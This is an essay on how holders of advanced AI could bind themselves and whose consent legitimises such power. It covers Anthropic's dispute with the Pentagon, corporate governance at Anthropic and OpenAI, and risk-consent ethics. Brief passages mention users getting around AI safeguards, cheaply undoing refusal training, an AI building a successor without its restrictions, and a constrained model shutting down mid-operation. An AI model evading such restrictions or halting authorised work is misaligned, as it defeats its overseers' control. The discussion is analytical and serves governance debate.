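A *foreclosure guarantee* is a step that makes a feared use of power very hard or impossible, rather than merely costly, so nobody has to work out how large *m* should be. With AI, a state could build systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them for trampling, even if the state orders them to.

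Both are well beyond what engineers can do reliably. Users often find ways to make AI systems do what their developers forbade, and someone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would have to check every known system and make sure there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking most of the large data centres in the United States. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

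An AI that refuses certain actions might build a successor that doesn't refuse them. Developers could try to make each generation pass its restrictions on to the next, but that would make mistakes harder to correct and could lock in bad principles forever.

Anthropic has published something that resembles a guarantee of the second kind. Its January 2026 "constitution" for its AI, Claude, tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that this document covers only the company's general models. Anthropic told *Time* that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the American military on the same constitution. The company also wrote the document and can change it.

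A dispute with the Pentagon soon showed the limits of this arrangement. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, relying on its contract because the constitution didn't apply. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly.

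Abiri argues that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. This seems harsh on Anthropic, which kept to its position when doing so was very inconvenient. But the company could have decided otherwise, and the people its restraint protected could not have made it keep to that position. A foreclosure guarantee would have to work even if Anthropic changed its mind.

### When rivals are unsure

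Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to make a credible promise to rivals who are confident that it will gain a decisive advantage and would want to trample them. Making one might take a great deal of policy work as well as technical breakthroughs. It would be much easier if the rivals were less sure.

Their model helps to show why. A rival should start a preventive war if the harm of being trampled, multiplied by its probability, is greater than the harm of the war. Suppose being trampled would be five times as bad as the war, so the rival attacks if it thinks the probability is above 20 percent. If the rival is certain that the United States will get the advantage, the Americans must convince it that the chance of misuse is below 20 percent. Now suppose the rival sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 percent chance that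 the United States would get it if so. The overall chance of the United States getting the advantage is then 30 percent, so the rival will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of misuse is below about 67 percent.

Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

In these conditions, several modest measures could help in combination. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. It could end the defence secretary's power to limit reports on certain secret weapons programmes to a handful of people in Congress. The president can also limit notice of covert operations to eight members of Congress, in some cases indefinitely. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike,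 though it would have to draft the law carefully. One earlier bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to a strike that machines completed in an afternoon.

Some of these steps could backfire. New rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were on the way.

This is useful advice for avoiding a war, but it does little to show that the strongest holder can bind itself. Rivals find the promise easier to believe here because they doubt that the holder will ever gain the power. If it did, the promise would be no stronger than before, and a rival that had relied on its doubts would be just as exposed.

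### Deposits, locks and automatic punishment

Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms that might still work against a holder with a real advantage, though all of them are speculative.

The first is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit by breaking its promise. If the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive country could wait until the day after to break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest avoiding this by housing large numbers of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, so there would be no need to bring them home, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same moment, before the host could react.

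*Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to know that the restriction was real, that the United States had few other weapons, and that nobody could fool the sensors. The operator would want to fake an attack so that it could strike first, while an enemy would want to hide a real one. A simpler rule, such as one that makes a missile disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location, not on who started the war.

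With *automatic degradation*, evidence of an American first strike would make the United States lose something important, perhaps by cutting power to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an enemy might fake the evidence, or a false alarm might cripple a country that had done nothing wrong. An override could prevent this, but a dominant state might use it to escape punishment.

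These ideas suit the problem better than vows, because they don't assume that other countries will still have influence over the holder. The coded locks on nuclear warheads offer some precedent, although they restrain officers and not the government that keeps the codes. A holder with the world's most capable AI would also have the best tools for getting around any lock. And the whole system would have to be in place before the holder gained its advantage, when a government would have the least reason to give up so much to guard against a danger that might never come. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today, and far from obvious that it should.

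### Anthropic's two special shares

AI companies have also promised restraint, and they too might become more powerful than the people they made those promises to. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, with an expected value of about $1.5 trillion. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that together determine who controls the company but carry no right to its profits.

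Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent five-member body with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors and include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. One trustee seat is empty.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other share through their own company. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the other three directors, so public shareholders would lose even if they all voted together. But Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

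Both arrangements can change:

- The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.
- The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the trust lost its share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

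Outsiders have long found it hard to tell how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Shortly before the share sale, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders do this. But the separate agreement that governs the trust was secret, and loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, wrote that changing the present structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

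So the trust could stop Anthropic's leaders only indirectly, by appointing new directors who could dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Under the certificate that loops read, the trust got advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule requiring the company to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

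The structure protects Anthropic well against investors who want quick profits, and it gives the founders a real rival within the company. It would be much weaker if the company became far more powerful. Votes count because courts enforce them and staff obey them. If a few people controlled AI systems that could defeat any opposition, they could ignore the trust's vote as easily as a judge's ruling. Even if the trust kept control, its five members, who choose one another, would hold that power themselves, and it isn't obvious who could stop them.

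### Saying no at OpenAI

A board with a clear right to act can still be forced to reverse its decision. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed hard for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety.

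The directors lost because OpenAI couldn't function without the people who supported Altman. The same dependence might restrain a chief executive in another dispute, since staff could threaten to leave over a reckless decision. But that threat may lose its force. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central business plan as getting its AI to build better AI, and any company that succeeded at this would need its researchers far less.

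OpenAI has since given its overseers more explicit powers. A non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, this is a stronger right than any Frazier found at Anthropic. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe to release. A company can also use an unreleased model to build its successor. One critic told Fortune in June that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement when it went public.

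Overseers also depend on employees to tell them what is happening. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

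The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

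The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reason to protect some information, since a leak about how to build a powerful model could help a less careful developer. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the punishment, so an employee with a genuine warning would have to trust the company to recognise it. A California law passed in 2025 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to public officials or to certain people inside the company. METR is in neither group, though a researcher might well want to talk to an expert evaluator before going to the attorney general.

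Employees who speak up can warn the people with the power to stop a company, but they can't stop it themselves. Their warnings would do little good once nobody outside the company was strong enough to act on them.

### A bill that waits for imminent danger

For now, a government can stop an AI company, as it did in June when officials made Anthropic cut off foreign users. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would not require a licence for organisations that evaluate models, and it would override some state laws.

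Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." Amodei's public proposal would let the government block a model that failed independent tests, and a failed test is much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe.

There is a case for involving a court. Officials who could shut down any AI company without giving reasons might use that power to punish critics or help a favoured rival. A judge could have asked for the details missing from the government's June order.

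The word "imminent" is harder to defend. By Coleman's rule, a 1 percent chance of killing millions of people could easily justify blocking a model, but a court might not call a danger imminent at those odds. The company would also hold much of the evidence. Without licences, nobody would have vetted the evaluators meant to find the danger.

Waiting also gives the company time to grow stronger. Today a government can enforce a court order by cutting off a data centre's electricity or stopping the supply of chips. If it waits until a company is about to become too powerful to restrain, and the danger is therefore imminent, those threats may have nearly stopped working. Parliament got its terms from William while he still needed money for his war. Similarly, a law to bind an AI company would have to take effect while the company still needed something the government could withhold.

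## Whose agreement gives a right to hold it

Even a holder that bound itself as tightly as possible would expose billions of people to some risk, because locks and laws can fail. Almost none of those people would have agreed to it. Scarry thinks no population can authorise weapons that a handful of people can fire. But people impose smaller risks on strangers every day without asking, so a lack of consent alone can't always make a risk wrong.

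### The taxi driver and the drawbridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping it. Any sane passenger would say no, since the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He grants that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But he thinks Altman had the stronger duty to hold back, because eight billion lives were at stake instead of four and nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger. Unlike Altman, the driver had also asked permission. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and the world survived, but that doesn't show the release was right,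 just as clearing the gap wouldn't show that the driver was right to jump.

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing the street carries some. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI. He gave his own as 2 percent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name his own figure, but he thinks the present risk is far above it and that developers should have to show a model is safe before releasing it.

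Aaronson also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every new model carried an independent 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 percent (0.98³⁵). A more basic difficulty is that he can speak only for himself. Someone else might accept only one chance in a million, and extinction would also kill the people who hadn't agreed to the higher risk.

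### Hansson's fair exchange

If nobody could expose another person to any risk of death without permission, driving would be forbidden, because every driver puts strangers at a slight risk of death. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adds in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that neighbours could veto each other's coal fires, and everyone would end up blocking everyone else. Limiting the right to refuse to risks above a minimum probability would avoid this, but nobody has found a principled way to choose that minimum.

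The usual alternative in risk analysis is to add up the expected harms and benefits and ignore who gets which. Hansson tests this with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a risk of one in 1,000 each. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas to 10, so this method favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. The same method would justify letting a few people risk everyone's lives for a large enough expected benefit, even if they kept most of it.

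Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what could override it. He tries five rules, each meant to repair the one before:

1. *A greater benefit outweighs the risk.* This lets one person suffer for another's gain.
2. *The benefit goes to the person at risk.* This would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey.
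3. *Alternatively, several people run the same risk under a system that benefits each of them.* Drivers can now accept danger from one another. But someone who lives near one factory and uses the products of another still can't trade one kind of risk for a different kind of benefit.
4. *The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage.* This allows such trades, but it would also let a lower class do all the dangerous work if its members were slightly better off than they would be outside society.
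5. *The system is also equitable*, so that the person gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson proposes the fifth rule as a preliminary answer. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, calls the first two approaches collectivist and individualist, and says that finding a principled compromise between them is a major challenge. His compromise is attractive because it requires a justification that could be given to each person at risk and still allows people to drive.

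### Trying the exchange on everyone

An invented example shows how much stricter Hansson's rule is than adding up benefits. Suppose a new technology has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives each person one extra year of life. A 75-year-old who expects to live ten more years would gain on average, because 0.98 × 11 − 10 is about 0.8 years. A ten-year-old who expects another 75 would lose, because 0.98 × 76 − 75 is about −0.5. Their combined gain is positive, so adding up benefits would permit the technology, but Hansson's rule would forbid it unless the child got something else in return.

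Drivers can make up for the risk they impose on one another by accepting the same risk. That won't work for power that could harm the whole planet. A farmer in Bolivia can't threaten Washington with missiles, and nobody would be safer if he could, so the holder of such power has to offer him something else.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the nearest thing to such a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty's five nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every state joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. This is better evidence of worldwide agreement than anything an AI company can point to. However, those five still have their weapons, and four other states hold theirs outside the treaty. Many governments think they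 have kept their side of the bargain and the nuclear powers haven't, which is partly why they wrote the later treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Under a fair system for ordinary risks, injured people also get compensation, and governments change the rules after a bad crash. After an extinction there would be nobody to compensate and no rules to change, so a holder would have to show beforehand that the benefits were a fair exchange for the risk. A holder of mirror bacteria clearly couldn't show this, because the bacteria offer people almost nothing. Whether a holder of nuclear weapons could show it depends on whether deterrence has prevented a world war. Advanced AI might offer everyone a great deal, but nobody has yet promised a definite share of it to people such as a farmer in Bolivia.

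Hansson's rule leaves open who decides whether an exchange is fair. A holder could declare its own terms generous and carry on.

### Procedure and results

Häggström doubts that individual consent can work for projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would stop such projects, but without vetoes some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it, which isn't informed consent in the medical sense. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which the dangers of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

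His proposal bases the right to hold power on a fair procedure. The main alternative is to base it on good results, as Raz does when he asks whether people would do better by following an authority. Someone who holds power can meet one standard without meeting the other. A company that secretly prevented a pandemic would have achieved excellent results without authorisation, and voters could fairly elect someone who goes on to start a pandemic.

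The case for judging power by its results is that people at risk mostly want to stay alive, and a perfect vote does little for those who die because of it. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) surveys several replies. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that rule by wise guardians demands more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has shown. Hélène Landemore thinks groups with varied ways of thinking make better decisions than experts, so even someone who cares only about results might prefer democracy. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise, a test that a secret arsenal would fail even if it were well run.

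For power that could harm the whole planet, procedure has a further advantage because people can check it in advance. Anyone can see today whether a government has held a vote. A holder can't point to its results until it has held the power for some time, and even 81 years without a nuclear attack is too little proof.

Even a fair national vote leaves out foreigners, and Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity. If the right to hold such power depends on its results, foreigners count too, since a death in Bolivia is as bad as one in Ohio. But the government that holds the power usually assesses those results itself, and it has a strong incentive to give its own citizens' safety more weight.

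Future people can't take part in any procedure, but they could have representatives. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't block a decision. Giving such representatives votes would be awkward, because future people may so outnumber the living that they would always win. An account based on results can include future people more easily, but its supporters have to decide whether it is bad for people never to exist. Häggström now considers that debate an impractical detour, since AI might kill people who are already alive.

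Rost also discusses Evan Fox-Decent's theory that a state holds power as a trustee, with a duty to act in its people's interests. A trustee can serve people who are unable to choose one, such as children and the unborn, but someone must be able to dismiss the trustee. If the power could harm the whole planet, living people with no stake in the holder's success would have to be able to take it away on behalf of those who can't.

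### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons led to a public fight over who should decide how the military uses Claude. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to allow unrestricted use or lose the company's contracts, according to PBS News' *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*. Officials also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to override the company's limits.

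In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) rejected the demand the day before the deadline. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence but present AI wasn't reliable enough for them. He also argued that surveillance law hadn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

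The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose but wanted permission for any lawful use. Breaking Defense quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions.

On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. He also designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts.

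The courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked the wider bans. She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The judges also worried that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

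In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet ruled on the request in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### Elected governments or private companies

During the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Altman asked whether an elected government or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI. He sided with government and said he was "terrified" of companies acting as if they had more power than it did. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* reports that he also raised the possibility of nationalisation.

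The case for his answer is strong. Voters can dismiss a government, and Congress and the courts can restrain it between elections. A chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors. As The Strategist argues, a democratic state has a kind of legitimacy that a company lacks, because it exists to serve all its people. An army also can't plan a war around a supplier that may object halfway through.

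The best case for Anthropic is that refusing to help isn't the same as ruling. The Pentagon could still buy from others, and OpenAI soon signed a contract. Scarry values soldiers' power to refuse to fight, and engineers who refuse to supply a weapon provide a similar check. "Lawful" is also a low standard when the law hasn't caught up with the technology. And the Pentagon was only one part of the elected government. Senator Edward Markey called its threats a "chilling abuse of government power" in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

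Both cases can be largely right. The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and a company may turn down work. Neither principle easily justifies barring contractors from unrelated business with a company because it turned the Pentagon down. But Anthropic's case would be much weaker if no one else could supply comparable AI, because its refusal would then be a real veto over national defence, and no one elected Amodei to exercise it.

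Altman also defers to the government only partly, since he would put his own judgement first in at least one case. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI wouldn't conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thinks it violates the Constitution. He also called the treatment of Anthropic an "extremely scary precedent".

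Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon claimed to speak for foreigners. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected people in the United States, and Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. A Kenyan whose messages an AI might read, or whom a drone might kill, cannot vote for the US president or Anthropic's board. The elected US government has a much better claim than a company to decide for Americans, but its election gives it no authority over the other 96 percent of humanity when a power endangers everyone.

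### What would count as public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. More than 133,000 people have signed the statement, according to Rost, and Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium early in 2026.

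Asking for both conditions makes sense, because scientists could agree that a system was safe while the public still didn't want it, and the public could want a system that wasn't safe. Critics can object that a ban also imposes a risk without consent, since people will die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. This harm is serious and grows with every year of delay. But a government can lift a mistaken ban, whereas nobody could undo the loss of control that the signatories fear.

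The statement doesn't define buy-in, but polls could give a first measure of it. In 2025 Häggström cited polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wanted to slow the race towards superintelligence.

Such results are some evidence that people in the West haven't given their approval. They are weaker evidence that people want a ban, because someone who finds the pace too fast may want slower progress rather than none, and someone who fears extinction may fear a Chinese lead more. A poll that found majority support wouldn't show that people had given their approval if most of them had thought about the question for only thirty seconds.

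Ireland used a more demanding method to decide whether to change its abortion law. In 2016 it gathered 99 randomly chosen citizens, who heard from experts and campaigners over several months and recommended a change. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. A similar process for superintelligence would inform people and let them decide, but a referendum in one country still couldn't authorise a risk to the rest.

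The result of a worldwide vote would depend heavily on how the votes were counted. The ten most populous countries contain more than half of humanity, so they could outvote everyone else if each person had one vote. If each country had one vote, the 97 smallest members of the United Nations would be a majority, even though they contain well under a tenth of the world's people. Requiring majorities of both people and countries would prevent either outcome. It would also make approval very hard to get, which seems right for a decision that nobody could reverse.

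Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for a vote. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. The complaint also cites the companies' own warnings. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That is far above Aaronson's 2 percent, but Amodei didn't say that all of those bad outcomes would be extinction.

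The groups say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work, which matters because that law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. It therefore gives the four organisations a way to sue over their staff time, but nobody can sue under it simply for being put at risk. Even if the groups win, a judge in San Francisco will have refused on behalf of the world's people without asking them, and the order won't bind developers in China. A lawsuit can make the companies justify themselves in public, but it is a poor substitute for legislation. Congress might now pass some, since the Democrats who won control of it in November have stressed the need to regulate AI.

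### A thermostat for the whole planet

Solar geoengineering raises the problem of consent even though it involves no hostile machine or weapon. The best-known method is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as volcanoes do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. A deliberate programme might cost a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. But it would change rainfall as well as temperature, and no country could opt out of its effects.

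In *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues argue that the world can't govern solar geoengineering fairly. The United Nations General Assembly can't make binding decisions of this kind, and five countries with vetoes dominate the Security Council. Biermann's group also fears that the prospect of artificial cooling will weaken efforts to cut emissions. They want governments to refuse to deploy the technology, fund its development or allow outdoor experiments.

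Joshua Horton and colleagues rejected a related argument in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2018). They deny that technologies have a fixed political character, and therefore that geoengineering must concentrate power or lead to rule by experts. They also deny that democracy includes a right to opt out, since people who lose a vote on defence or interest rates have to live with the result too. They argue only that nothing about geoengineering prevents it from being democratic, not that it would be democratic in practice.

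The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Horton and colleagues are right that collective decisions always bind some people who voted against them. But those people had a vote, while a Bangladeshi farmer would have none if the American or Chinese government decided to cool the planet. Biermann and colleagues are also right that no existing body could give that farmer a fair say. That is a reason to wait until such a body exists, but it doesn't show that creating one is impossible.

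It is also unclear whom a ban would protect. In 2021 Harvard researchers postponed a balloon flight over northern Sweden after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and later abandoned the project. The flight would only have tested equipment, so the council was objecting mainly to where the research might lead. But Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed about 30,000 people in 30 countries and found more support for such technologies in the global South, where many of the people most exposed to heat live. Biermann's proposed ban would prevent others from making the decision without them, but it could also deny them a technology they might choose.

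People could later vote to end a geoengineering programme, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two. After decades of use, governments would have to phase it out slowly, since a sudden stop would bring back the suppressed warming dangerously fast. But if people agreed to a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, neither they nor anyone born afterwards could ever withdraw that agreement.
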